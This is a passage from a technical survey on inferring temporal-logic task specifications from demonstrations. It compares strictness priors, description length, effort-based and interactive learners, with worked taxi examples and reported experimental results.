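So the incomplete formulas probably came from a prior that gave each clause a 20% chance of being absent. The experiment shows that the size principle can resolve that uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether the principle can overcome a preference for short formulas. The arithmetic suggests it can. With an inclusion probability of 0.2, the odds in favour of each clause would start at 1 to 4, and three demonstrations would raise them to 2 to 1.

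### Results on simulated and real tasks

In the simulated tests, an agent visited points on a plane while avoiding threats whose positions changed at random between demonstrations. Shah and colleagues tried three tasks with different amounts of ordering:

| Task | Result with the strictness-sensitive likelihood |
|---|---|
| four points in a fixed order | one prior over orderings recovered the exact formula with enough demonstrations; another still had not after 30 |
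| five points, three of them in a fixed order | from 10 demonstrations on, the true formula was among the five most probable |
| five points in any order | from 10 demonstrations on, the true formula was the most probable |

The two priors in the first row differ in how they generate orderings. The less successful one arranges the subtasks in branching trees and tends to produce longer chains. It also added more orderings than the other prior did in the task that required none.

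The real task was setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces. Six people gave 71 demonstrations. The true formula required them to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece that the meal called for, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the better prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had one extra rule, that the fork goes down before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule, and the likelihood allows for some violations because demonstrators make mistakes.

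Shah and colleagues call such rules "extra" orders, and write that they over-constrain the task but don't cause incorrect behaviour. That is true for a robot that can reach both pieces. But a robot that can't reach the fork would leave the spoon off the table too, and a program that used the formula to judge people would reject four acceptable place settings.

They report more than 90% similarity to the true formula on both the simulated tasks and the table-setting task. Similarity is the number of clauses the two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. The true table-setting formula has 12 clauses, so a learner would score 92% whether it added the fork rule (12/13) or dropped the centrepiece rule (11/12). We therefore can't tell from the score whether a method tends to add accidental rules or lose safety requirements.

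The centrepiece rule is encouraging because the learner kept a prohibition without seeing a labelled violation. But this rule was the only "always" clause on the user's list, and it happened to be a real requirement. In a harder test, the list would have included several things that nobody touched, and the learner would have had to work out which ones mattered.

Simulated air-combat exercises came closer to such a test. An expert judged 24 missions against three objectives, and Shah and colleagues trained their learner on successful missions only. It correctly labelled 63%, 100% and 63% of the failed missions for the three objectives, whereas a neural network trained on the same successes labelled every mission a success. This is good evidence that a preference for strictness can make positive examples useful. However, the learner's overall scores were modest (0.44, 0.66 and 0.60, where 1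 is perfect). It identified every failure for the second objective, so all its errors there must have been successful missions that it rejected.

When Shah and colleagues trained the model on all 24 missions, including the failures, the learned formulas were more accurate but still contained accidental conditions. For the objective of losing no more than 25% of friendly aircraft, the formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and friendly forces to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. The researchers acknowledge that the objective required neither, and say the model included both conditions because they often occurred when the objective was met.

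### The strictest formula below a size limit

A learner can also pursue strictness without probabilities, by looking for a formula that fits the demonstrations and accepts as little else as possible. On its own, this only memorises the data, because the strictest formula that fits {p};{g} accepts that trace and nothing else. Roy and colleagues therefore add a size limit n, as Avellaneda and Petrenko did for automata in 2018. The learner then has to find a formula of size at most n that fits all the demonstrations, where no other such formula is stricter.

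Their main LTLf algorithm starts with `true` and tightens it step by step:

1. A solver looks for a formula within the size limit that fits the demonstrations and rejects at least one trace that the current hypothesis accepts.
2. If the new formula is stricter than the current hypothesis, it becomes the hypothesis.
3. Otherwise it accepts some trace that the current hypothesis rejects. The learner adds that trace to a list of negative examples, which every later candidate has to reject. This is safe because any formula stricter than the hypothesis rejects the trace too.
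4. When the solver finds no more candidates, the learner returns the current hypothesis.

The negative examples in step 3 help the search but carry no information about the task, because the learner invents them and nobody has confirmed that they violate anything.

Which conditions come back depends heavily on the size limit. With the single demonstration {p};{g} and n = 2, the formulas p and X g both fit, and no fitting formula within the limit is stricter than either, so the learner may return X g and lose the pick-up. With n = 4, one of the strictest formulas is p ∧ X g, "a pick-up at the first step and an arrival at the second". This formula restores the pick-up but also requires the exact timing. A second demonstration with a pause, {p};{};{g}, would rule it out.

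Roy and colleagues tested the method on 12 common LTL patterns, using 10,000 positive ten-step traces for each and a size limit of 10. In five cases, the learned formula was at least as strict as the true one. In the other seven, it accepted some trace that the true formula rejects, so part of the requirement was missing even though the method favors strict formulas. A second algorithm, which relies entirely on invented negative examples, learned a formula at least as strict as the true one in only three cases.

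Some of these losses may be due to incomparable formulas like p and X g. Others may come from a shortcut in the main algorithm. To guarantee that no stricter formula exists, the solver may have to consider traces of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, which is 2^2048 for n = 10. Roy and colleagues capped the length at eight steps. They say this gives up the guarantee but the formulas were good enough in practice.

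They also applied the method to 10,000 traces from a simulated drone and found, among other things, that a change in yaw (the direction the nose points) always comes with a change in roll (the sideways tilt). This is a useful description of how the drone flies, but we can't tell from the traces whether anyone would want to require it of another drone.

*Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only* (Ehlers, Gavran and Neider, 2020) eliminates the competing answers by using automata made of chains of states, where each chain describes one way a trace can violate the property. The automaton rejects a trace if any chain does. For G(a → F b), one chain of two states is enough. It moves to its second state at a step that has a without b, and rejects the trace if b never follows. The limit n now applies to the length of each chain, and the number of chains is unlimited, so the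 learner can collect every chain of length at most n that rejects none of the demonstrations. The result is the strictest automaton possible for that n, and any other equally strict solution accepts exactly the same traces.

Ehlers and colleagues tried this on ten properties of a protocol that lets the parts of a computer chip share a connection. With up to 50,000 positive traces and a suitable n, the learner found the correct property every time, usually in about a second. With few traces, the automata became very large because no demonstration had yet refuted many of the chains, and the program often ran out of time. When n was too small, the automaton for one property was too permissive. They don't settle how to choose n, but suggest raising it until the result stops changing.

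### Paying for strictness in bits

Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, replaces the fixed size limit with a price. It recommends the formula that minimises

(bits to write down the formula) + (bits to write down the demonstrations, given the formula).

A longer formula adds bits to the first part. Making a formula stricter shortens the second part, because fewer traces are left to choose from. If a formula accepts M traces of the right length, log₂ M bits are enough to identify one of them.

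The trade-off can be calculated for F g and F(p ∧ F g). There are 4^3 = 64 traces of three steps over p and g. Eight of them contain no g, so F g accepts 56. F(p ∧ F g) rejects the 20 traces in which every g comes strictly before every p, including the eight with no g, so it accepts 44. Each demonstration therefore takes 5.81 bits under F g and 5.46 under F(p ∧ F g), a difference of log₂(56/44), or 0.35 bits. With two propositions, eight symbols are enough if ¬F¬ stands in for G, so each symbol takes three bits. F(p ∧ F g) has three more symbols than F g, so it takes nine more bits to write. After 26 demonstrations, F(p ∧ F g) needs fewer bits in total.

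The number depends heavily on how long the demonstrations are:

| Steps per demonstration | Traces F g accepts | Traces F(p ∧ F g) accepts | Saving per demonstration | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 44 | 0.35 bits | 26 |
| 5 | 992 | 912 | 0.12 bits | 75 |
| 10 | 1,047,552 | 1,042,432 | 0.007 bits | 1,274 |

Over ten steps, a random trace will almost certainly contain a pick-up followed by an arrival, so requiring one rules out little. A prohibition rules out more as traces get longer, because each step is another chance to break it. In the four-bit code from the Occam bound, which counts ¬r as a single symbol, adding G ¬r ("never run a red light") to F g takes three more symbols (∧, G and ¬r), or 12 bits, and saves one bit per step. With three-step demonstrations, the saving equals the added length after four demonstrations and exceeds it from the fifth on. With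 ten-step demonstrations, it exceeds the added length from the second on. Such a learner is therefore much quicker to restore a prohibition than a missing subtask, which is useful for safety.

Göbl's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples* (2023), applied this principle to LTL. There seems to be no peer-reviewed study of the same method. Göbl's program samples random formulas, discards those that don't fit the traces, and ranks the rest by combining a simplicity score with a strictness score. It recovered a range of properties from 50 traces and the whole benchmark from 1,000. Göbl contrasts these figures with the 10,000 and 50,000 traces used in the two earlier studies, but those studies may have used more traces than their methods needed.

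The ranking also differs from the calculation above because one of Göbl's strictness scores for finite traces is 1/M, however many demonstrations there are. Multiplying it by a simplicity score that halves with each node, another of the thesis's options, gives F g a score of 1/224 and F(p ∧ F g) a score of 1/1,408. F g still scores about six times higher after any number of demonstrations. More traces can eliminate formulas, but they can't change the ratio between the scores of two that fit. To recover the pick-up, the strictness score has to count once for every demonstration, as it does in the size principle.

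### Requirements and accidents earn the same credit

The counts of 44 and 56 don't depend on what p means. If we replace the pick-up with b, "the taxi is on a bridge", F(b ∧ F g) also accepts 44 of the 64 traces over b and g. Every route to the goal in the training town crosses a bridge, so this formula also fits every demonstration, and it overtakes F g after 26 demonstrations, just as the pick-up formula does. A preference for short formulas drops both conditions and a sufficiently strong preference for strict ones keeps both, so neither preference separates the pick-up, which is required, from the bridge crossing, which is an accident of the town's layout.

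The credit comes entirely from the 12 traces that F g accepts and the longer formula rejects. For the pick-up, these are traces such as {g};{};{}, in which the taxi arrives with no passenger. Such traces can't occur in Taxi, so their absence isn't evidence of what the demonstrator wanted, but the size principle counts it as a sign that the demonstrator was avoiding them. The learner therefore reaches the right formula by attributing to the demonstrator a restriction that the environment imposed. A likelihood that counted only feasible traces would give the pick-up no credit.

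A preference for strict formulas works less well for rules whose trigger never occurred in the demonstrations. If no siren sounds in them, the formula G ¬s, "no siren ever sounds", fits them, and it is both shorter and stricter than the real rule about pulling over, G(s → F y). So the learner adds the wrong rule. When a siren sounds in a new town, the taxi violates that rule whether or not it pulls over, so the rule gives no guidance on which to do.

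Even a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every formula instead of committing to one, becomes almost certain that crossing a bridge is part of the task. Under the likelihood that doubles with each clause, 20 demonstrations multiply the odds for any clause they all satisfy by about a million.

A defender of strictness can answer that accidental patterns don't hold up over many demonstrations. Any demonstration that breaks such a pattern counts against it, while a careful demonstrator never breaks a real requirement. This works well when the demonstrations vary. In Shah and colleagues' task with five points in any order, if the agent chose the order at random each time, the chance that a given pair of points came in the same order in all ten demonstrations is 1/512. There are ten pairs, so the chance that any accidental ordering survived is at most 2%, which fits their finding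 that ten demonstrations were enough.

Human habits last longer. If people put the fork before the spoon 67 times in 71, the habit has a 22% chance of holding through 26 demonstrations. A pattern that the environment enforces never breaks. Ehlers and colleagues say that their method converges on the right property as long as every trace has some chance of occurring. They met this condition in their experiments by generating traces at random from everything the property allowed. The bridge town doesn't meet it, because no run there reaches the goal by dry land.

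Another defence is that although a strict learner will keep some accidental conditions, this is a better mistake than omitting real ones. If a taxi has learned that it must cross a bridge, it can't find a plan in a town without a river, and its owner will soon notice. By contrast, a taxi that hasn't learned to carry its passenger can drive off alone and report success. This is a strong argument for leaning towards strictness when violations are dangerous and delays do little harm. It is weaker when failing to act is itself harmful, as with a robot that brings medicine. An accidental rule can also go unnoticed if the robot can obey it, for example by taking a long detour over a bridge it doesn't need.

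The remaining option is to stop the learner from considering accidental patterns. If b isn't among the propositions, no formula can mention bridges. Shah and colleagues' users do this when they list the possible subtasks and constraints. Zhang and colleagues go further by letting the user state constraints on the formula itself, which their tool ATLAS passes to a solver along with the examples. Within a well-chosen list, strictness is a good way to decide which conditions to keep, because most of the conditions it could restore are worth having. But the list can't come from the demonstrations, so someone who already knows the task has to decide to include passengers and leave out bridges.

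## What does the demonstrator's effort reveal about the task?

A preference for strict formulas credits the pick-up and the bridge equally because it compares the demonstrations with every conceivable trace. Comparing them with what the demonstrator could have done instead is more informative. In the invented town from earlier, an empty taxi can reach the goal in 4 steps, while fetching the passenger first takes 9. If F g were the whole task, a driver who fetched the passenger would be wasting five steps, so a driver who does it on every trip probably wants the passenger. In the town where every route crosses a bridge, drivers cannot avoid it, so their crossings are no evidence of what they want.

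### Comparison with random behaviour

In the grid with lava and recharging tiles, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared how often the demonstrators satisfied each candidate formula φ with how often random actions would. Let s be the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ, and let r be the probability that an agent acting at random in the same environment would satisfy φ. Their model starts with the probability of producing a demonstration by random actions and multiplies it by s/r if the demonstration satisfies φ, or by (1 − s)/(1 − r) if it doesn't. This follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming nothing about the demonstrators except that they satisfy φ with probability s.

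Over n demonstrations, φ gains the following number of bits compared with the hypothesis that the demonstrators acted at random:

n · [s · log₂(s/r) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − r))]

The bracket is large when s and r are far apart, even if the demonstrators satisfied φ less often than random actions would. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any formula for which s is below r. If every demonstration satisfies φ, the bracket becomes log₂(1/r), so a formula gains more when random actions rarely satisfy it.

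This resembles the size principle, except that it counts only feasible runs and weights them by how often random actions produce them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several formulas are nested and the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, the strictest scores at least as well as the others. This let their search compute r for only 172 of the 930 candidates and finish in about 95 seconds. The score has no penalty for length, so the short list of candidates is what kept the learner from memorising the demonstrations.

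With a penalty for length, we can calculate when a longer formula pays for itself. As before, F(p ∧ F g) takes nine more bits to write than F g. Suppose every demonstration satisfies both formulas and random actions satisfy F g in 20% of runs:

| Random runs that satisfy F(p ∧ F g) | Gain per demonstration | Demonstrations needed to repay 9 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 bits | no number is enough |
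| 19% | 0.07 bits | 122 |
| 10% | 1 bit | 9 |
| 5% | 2 bits | 5 |
| 1% | 4.3 bits | 3 |

The first row describes the Taxi environment, where the two formulas agree on every feasible run and so have the same random rate. The formula that includes the pick-up gains no advantage there, however many demonstrations the learner sees. In a town where a taxi can arrive empty, the rates might be 20% and 5%, and five demonstrations would be enough.

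The bridge condition also gains no support in a town where every route crosses a bridge. This improves on the strict learner, which became almost certain that crossing a bridge was part of the task. The drawback is that the new learner ignores everything the environment enforces, including the pick-up in Taxi.

The comparison with random behaviour doesn't quite measure effort either. Suppose a town has several routes to the goal, and the shortest crosses a bridge. Drivers in a hurry always take it. Random driving might reach the goal in 20% of runs, but via the bridge in only 5%. These are the same figures as for the pick-up, so after five demonstrations the learner would infer that crossing the bridge is required. The model doesn't penalise extra steps, so it can't account for drivers choosing the bridge only to save time.

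### Allowing for bad luck

The 2017 model also handles chance badly. It raises the probability of whole runs that satisfy φ, including any luck they involve, so it describes an agent who is unusually fortunate as well as purposeful. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replace it with a model of an agent who can't foresee the wind. It works backwards from the end of the run:

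1. A finished run has the value θ if it satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The value Q of an action is the average value of the situations it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The value V of a situation is ln Σ e^Q, summed over the available actions.
4. The agent chooses each action with probability e^(Q − V).

The number θ measures how reliably the agent pursues the task. If the last move offers two options, one that certainly satisfies φ and one that certainly doesn't, an agent with θ = 0 chooses the right one half the time, and an agent with θ = 3 does so 95% of the time. The learner sets θ so that the modelled agent succeeds as often as the demonstrators did. A direct calculation would take time exponential in the length of the run, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge equivalent situations, so the number of situations they have to store grows only linearly with length.

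The test used a grid in which the agent slipped to the left on one move in 32. The task was again to recharge without touching lava and to dry off first if wet, this time within ten steps. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time, and the learner was not told which one. Each score below is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrations' probability under a candidate formula to their probability under random behaviour.

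| Candidate task | Score |
|---|---|
| anything goes | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| recharge | 5 |
| don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| all three conditions | 27 |

The true task scored highest despite the failed run. Adding the lava rule to the other two conditions raised the score by 12 points, but adding it to "recharge" alone lowered the score from 5 to 4. A learner would therefore have discarded the lava rule if it had tried that rule before the drying rule. The test covered only eight candidates chosen by hand, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to find good candidates and how to set their prior probabilities.

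Another test used a single failed demonstration, in which an agent tried to reach a recharging tile without touching lava but failed because of the wind. The new model made the true task more than three times as likely as each of the alternatives. The 2017 model narrowly ranked the true task last and ranked every candidate below random behaviour. This is because its formula fixes s at 0.9, so a failed run contributes a factor of 0.1/(1 − r), which is below 1 unless random actions succeed more than 90% of the time. The 2017 model uses only the fact that the run failed, while the new one also uses what the agent was trying to do at each step.

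When nothing is random, the two models give the same results, so the new model would still give credit to a bridge that merely lies on the shortest route.

### Searching for the surprising move

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* addresses the problem of finding candidates. It uses the same kind of agent model and describes tasks as automata, of which there are infinitely many. In its main example, the agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushes it down on one move in 32. It tries to move left, slips onto a water tile, makes a detour to a drying tile and then heads towards a recharging tile. The learner already knows that the agent has to recharge and avoid lava, and it has to work out the rest:

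1. The learner starts with a small automaton that requires only recharging and avoiding lava.
2. A planner calculates how probable each of the agent's moves would be if that were the whole task. The detour is surprising, because the wet agent could have gone straight to the recharging tile.
3. The learner guesses that this shortcut is a negative example. If recharging while wet didn't count as success, the detour would make sense. Similarly, it can guess that the agent's own path, continued to the recharging tile, is a positive example.
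4. A solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the guessed labels, and the learner picks one at random, strongly favouring the smaller ones. One of the simplest requires the agent to dry off between water and recharging.
5. The learner scores the new automaton by its size plus a weight times its surprise, where surprise is −ln of the probability of the demonstrations under that task. A lower total is better. The learner always keeps an improvement and occasionally keeps a worse automaton, so that it doesn't get stuck, and then returns to step 2. Every ten rounds it goes back to one of the best automata so far.

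The total in step 5 is a description length, so it still favors small automata, but a larger automaton has a lower total if it makes the agent's choices sufficiently less surprising. Nobody has confirmed the guessed labels, as with the negative examples that Roy and colleagues' learner invents, but each guess here concerns a path that the agent could have taken, and a later guess can override it.

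In the experiment that started with this knowledge and one unfinished demonstration, the search found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In a second experiment, the learner had two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge of the task. The best automaton in both experiments included the drying rule, and in the second it also included the rule against touching lava. The automata differed from the true one in details that had little or no effect on behaviour in that grid. Two other searches, one that listed automata in order of size and one that chose where to relabel at random, did clearly worse after the same number of rounds. All three searches used the same score, so the comparison shows that surprise guides the search well. It doesn't test whether the score picks the right task in general, and both experiments used the same task in the same grid.

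The demonstration revealed the drying rule only because the agent slipped. In the other demonstration, the agent goes directly to the recharging tile and never gets wet, so the run satisfies the drying rule without triggering it and contains no detour to explain. If each run included one move beside the water, the learner would need 95 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip. A grid with water across the short route would reveal the rule without any wind. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues later wrote in *L\*LM* that methods for learning automata from demonstrations are generally not sample-efficient. Rules with rare triggers are probably part of the reason.

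### Rejecting a formula because the demonstration cost too much

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) measures effort directly as a cost, such as distance or joint movement. It assumes that the demonstrator tries to minimise this cost while satisfying an unknown LTL formula. Demonstrations may be imperfect, but the paper assumes that each one's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible cost, for a known δ.

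The learner proposes a smallest formula that fits the demonstrations. A planner then searches for a run that satisfies it and has a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. If the planner finds one, that run must violate the true formula, since otherwise the demonstrator would have been more wasteful than the assumption allows. The learner then rejects the proposal, adds the run as a negative example and tries again, moving to larger formulas when none of the current size are left.

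For the taxi, suppose δ is 0.7 and the driver took 9 steps to fetch the passenger and reach the goal. Any run under 9/1.7, or about 5.3 steps, must then violate the task. An empty taxi can reach the goal in 4 steps, which satisfies F g, so F g can't be the whole task. The learner gets the negative example it needed without anyone having to demonstrate it.

Chou and colleagues also learn where the relevant regions lie. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any locally optimal path must satisfy. Roughly, if a path bends where a straight line would take less effort, some constraint must account for the bend. In a small example, this method recovered the exact box that a demonstrator had made a detour to visit. An existing tool that searches for a formula the demonstrations satisfy tightly returned different boxes on different runs, all equally tight.

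The method provably returns a shortest formula under which every demonstration is optimal, if the language contains such a formula. This guarantee requires that each demonstration be locally optimal and that the planner find a run that takes less effort whenever one exists. The method therefore still favors short formulas, but only among those the demonstrator could not have satisfied with less effort. The planner used for complicated systems can miss an easier run, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the main experiments.

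In one of these, a robot arm with seven joints had to press the button on a tap, grasp a cup and carry it to a customer, keeping the cup within a safe range of angles after grasping it. The learner received two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, with δ = 0.7, and took three rounds of about 30 minutes each. The first formula allowed the button and the cup in either order and restricted the cup's angle only once the arm had reached the customer. A lower-effort run that tilted the cup on the way ruled out this formula. The second formula applied the angle rule from the grasp onwards, and the third, the true formula, added the correct order. Only one of the two demonstrations revealed the order, because the other began from a position where reversing it saved no effort.

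Both demonstrations also passed through a region unrelated to the task, and the learner left it out. Chou and colleagues say this happened because the smallest formula was too small to include the region and because visiting it took no extra effort. The same reasoning gives the right answer for the bridge on the shortest route, where the comparison with random behaviour gives the wrong one.

In another experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. From four demonstrations, the learner recovered the formula, the regions and the weights of the cost function in 44 minutes. It also had to infer which label belonged to which place, and with only one demonstration it swapped the labels of the building and one of the regions. A second demonstration corrected this.

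### Conditions that cost nothing

Chou and colleagues also show that their method can miss a rule when following it takes the demonstrator no extra effort. A robot had to fetch a mug, go to a coffee machine and then go to a goal, while avoiding obstacles. From one demonstration, the learner recovered everything except the rule that the robot must visit the coffee machine before the goal. The most efficient route on that floor plan went to the coffee machine first anyway, so the demonstration was optimal with or without the rule. The learner recovered the full task when it was also given a demonstration from a floor plan where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal.

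The limit follows from the same two costs that determine what a planner will do. The cheapest run that satisfies φ but violates the condition c has cost m, and the cheapest run that satisfies both has cost n. An optimal demonstrator who wants φ ∧ c will produce a run of cost n. This run is evidence against φ only if m is less than n, which is also when a planner that receives φ would violate c. The method therefore detects omissions that would cause trouble in the training environment, but misses those that would cause trouble only in other environments. In the earlier town with a toll on empty taxis, bringing the passenger is cheaper, so the drivers' runs don't show whether they want the passenger. If the town abolishes the toll, a planner that receives F g will leave the passenger behind.

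Allowing for imperfect demonstrators means that more of the task's conditions go undetected. With δ = 0.7, a shortcut counts as evidence only if it saves more than 41% of the demonstrator's steps. If the passenger waited so close to the route that the trip took 6 steps with the pickup and 4 without it, F g would remain a candidate, even though a planner given F g would still skip the passenger to save two steps.

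The comparison with random behaviour can recover some conditions that take no effort to meet. If drivers always keep the doors locked, and random actions would often unlock them, the learner gives credit to locked doors. But it gives the same credit to any habit that random actions would break, so it can't distinguish a safety rule from a preference for the left-hand lane. Effort is better evidence because people rarely make an effort for something they don't want.

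Some recent work avoids the problem by having the user supply the safety conditions instead of inferring them. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), the learner infers the task and the demonstrator's preferences from the demonstrations, and the automaton it returns must reject every trace that violates the user's safety formula. This enforces any condition the user remembers to write down, whether or not satisfying it took the demonstrator any effort.

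### Careless demonstrators

All these methods need an assumption about how good the demonstrator is, and a wrong one can cause errors in either direction. Suppose the task is only F g, but the driver wanders and takes 5 steps instead of 4. A learner that assumes perfect driving (δ = 0) rejects F g and has to invent a requirement to explain the extra step. With δ = 0.7 it would keep F g but also miss the passenger who adds only two steps. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations. Their method also assumes that every demonstration succeeds, and they leave mislabelled ones to future work.

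The comparison with random behaviour still works when some demonstrations fail, but failures quickly weaken the evidence. With the same rates of 20% and 5%, suppose every demonstration reaches the goal but one in five does so without a passenger. The gain for F(p ∧ F g) over F g falls from 2 bits per demonstration to 0.43, so offsetting nine bits takes about 21 demonstrations instead of five. If more than about 27% of demonstrations lack a passenger, the learner prefers F g no matter how many it sees.

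Related work infers an agent's constraints when its goal is already known. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. It can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one careless run through a forbidden area prevents it from learning that the area is forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) also considers constraints that the demonstrator accepts some risk of violating, and infers the constraint and the accepted level of risk together.

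Random mistakes are easier to handle than deliberate effort that isn't part of the task, because they tend to cancel out over many demonstrations. A driver demonstrating how to fetch a passenger might stop for petrol on every trip. The driver needs the fuel, but the stop isn't part of the task. If the cost function doesn't include fuel, the stop looks as deliberate as fetching the passenger, and further trips by the same driver raise the probability the learner assigns to the stop being required.

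## How can a learner find out that a condition is missing?

The smallest-formula learner left the pick-up out of its formula because nobody had labelled a trace with an arrival but no pick-up. A person has to think of such a trace before labelling it. A learner that asks questions can construct the trace itself, so the person only has to say whether it is acceptable.

### What the teacher has to do

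Camacho and McIlraith describe a simple learner of this kind. It finds the smallest formula that fits the examples, and a teacher then checks whether that formula is equivalent to the intended one. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a trace on which the two formulas disagree, which the learner adds to its examples before searching again. In their tests, the learner recovered p U q from only three positive and four negative traces, and the number of examples grew linearly with the size of the formula.

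However, the teacher in those tests was a program that already had the target formula. It built an automaton for the traces that one formula accepts and the other rejects, then searched it for an example. A human teacher would have to read F g, notice that it permits an empty taxi, and write a trace that shows the problem, and someone who can do that has little need for the learner.

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, a tool that requires less of the user. The user types a command in English and steers a simulated robot through the task once. LtlTalk generates negative examples on the assumption that the user would have stopped earlier if part of the run had been enough, and would not have picked up more items than necessary. A solver then generates up to five formulas, favouring short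 ones and ones that match words in the command. The tool shows the user short runs that satisfy only one of the two leading formulas, and the user accepts or rejects each run.

On ten tasks with five runs each, LtlTalk found the intended formula in 38 of 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 questions. Without the English description, it succeeded in only 9 runs. The questions also mattered, because the intended formula ranked first in only 15 runs before the user answered any. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) also combines natural language with demonstrations, but for a related logic that describes numerical signals.

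The invented examples would not make the learner keep the pick-up as a condition. Given the demonstration {p};{g}, the first assumption produces the negative example {p}, since stopping after the pick-up was not enough. But F g, which doesn't require the pick-up, also rejects {p}, so F g remains a candidate.

Questions also can't recover a formula that isn't among the five candidates. One command was to get one item from tile (1,2) and one from tile (3,1). Even with a large enough size limit, LtlTalk returned "get the item from (1,2) and later the one from (3,1)". This formula is shorter than the intended one because the tool's language has a single operator for "before", but it adds an order that the command didn't specify. A second demonstration solved the problem.

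### Comparing every rival

Roy and Huang avoid a short list by keeping every consistent formula up to a size limit. Their learner works as follows:

1. The teacher labels ten initial traces.
2. The learner takes a smallest consistent formula as its hypothesis.
3. It picks another consistent formula, the rival, and searches for a trace on which the two disagree.
4. If no such trace exists, it discards the rival without asking anything.
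5. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace, which refutes either the hypothesis or the rival. If it refutes the hypothesis, the rival takes over. The learner also removes every other formula that the label contradicts, then returns to step 3.
6. When no rival of the current size or smaller remains, the learner adds the consistent formulas of the next size and continues up to the limit.

Suppose the hypothesis is F g, the rival is F(p ∧ F g), and the learner may ask about any sequence of steps. The shortest trace that satisfies one formula but not the other is {g}, an arrival with no pick-up, so the learner asks whether that would be acceptable. If the teacher says no, the learner rules out F g. The learner still starts with short formulas, but it doesn't stop at the first one that fits, so length no longer decides the outcome.

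The method can also test rules whose trigger never occurred in the demonstrations. The trace {s};{g} satisfies F g but not F g ∧ G(s → F y), "reach the goal, and pull over whenever a siren sounds". So the learner can include a siren in its question even if no demonstration contained one, provided that s and y are among its propositions.

The size limit is a serious obstacle here. The formula with the siren rule has size 8, the largest size searched in the main experiments, and adding the pick-up brings it to 11. If the number of formulas kept growing as it did between sizes 8 and 9, there would be more than a billion up to size 11, even with only three propositions.

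### Results on 36 targets

Roy and Huang tested their learner on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any trace over three propositions. The other 16 came from the environments Taxi, Office world and two sizes of DoorKey, where it could ask only about feasible traces. A program that knew the target acted as the teacher. They ran the learner five times on each target, with different random seeds, for a total of 100 runs with unrestricted traces and 80 in the environments.

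Roy and Huang compared two stopping rules. The exhaustive rule compares the hypothesis with every rival. The cheaper rule stops searching the current size class once the three top-ranked rivals produce no question. They also varied the order in which rivals come up:

| Order of rivals | Free runs solved, all rivals | Free runs solved, three rivals | Environment runs solved, all rivals | Environment runs solved, three rivals |
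|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest first | 100 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| most similar behaviour first | 100 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| least similar behaviour first | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| most even split of the candidates first | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |

With the exhaustive rule and the smallest rivals first, the teacher labelled an average of 16.2 traces per run on free traces and 12.5 in environments, including the initial sample. The learner therefore asked an average of only 6.2 and 2.5 further questions. On free traces, the average rose from 10.6 labels for targets of size 2 to 20.9 for size 7, where the learner searched up to 5.1 million formulas. Such a small number of labels is plausible because halving 5.1 million candidates 22 times leaves about one.

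The rule that checks only the top three rivals fails when all three are equivalent to the hypothesis and a different formula is further down the list. This happens more often in environments, where the exhaustive learner discarded about 310 equivalent rivals per run, compared with about 14 on free traces. In Office world, the three-rival rule succeeded in only 5 of 35 runs when the smallest rivals came first. Checking only three rivals saves the teacher about four questions per environment run, which seems too few to justify failing half the time.

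Success in an environment means only that the learned formula agrees with the target on every feasible trace there. The exhaustive learner returned the target as written in 85 of the 100 free runs but in only 30 of the 80 environment runs. Some of the other 50 formulas from the environment runs are equivalent to the target, as the other 15 from the free runs must be. Others, such as F g in place of F(p ∧ F g), would differ from the target elsewhere. Roy and Huang do not count the two kinds separately, so we can't tell how often the learner lost part of the task.

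### Testing at random

A more familiar way to check a learned formula is to test it on fresh random traces. If it agrees with the teacher on all of 60 traces, its error on that source of traces is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Roy and Huang ran such tests on the formulas from the three-rival rule. Sixty tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas on free traces, but only 3 of 135 in environments.

Raising the number of tests to 300 exposed 21 of the 135 formulas: all 15 in DoorKey, 6 of the 105 in Office world and none of the 15 in Taxi. The guarantee still held, because the remaining formulas disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs. A formula with that error rate passes 60 tests 89% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about 1,500 tests. Searching for a disagreement can produce the same evidence with one question.

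### Hints in plain language

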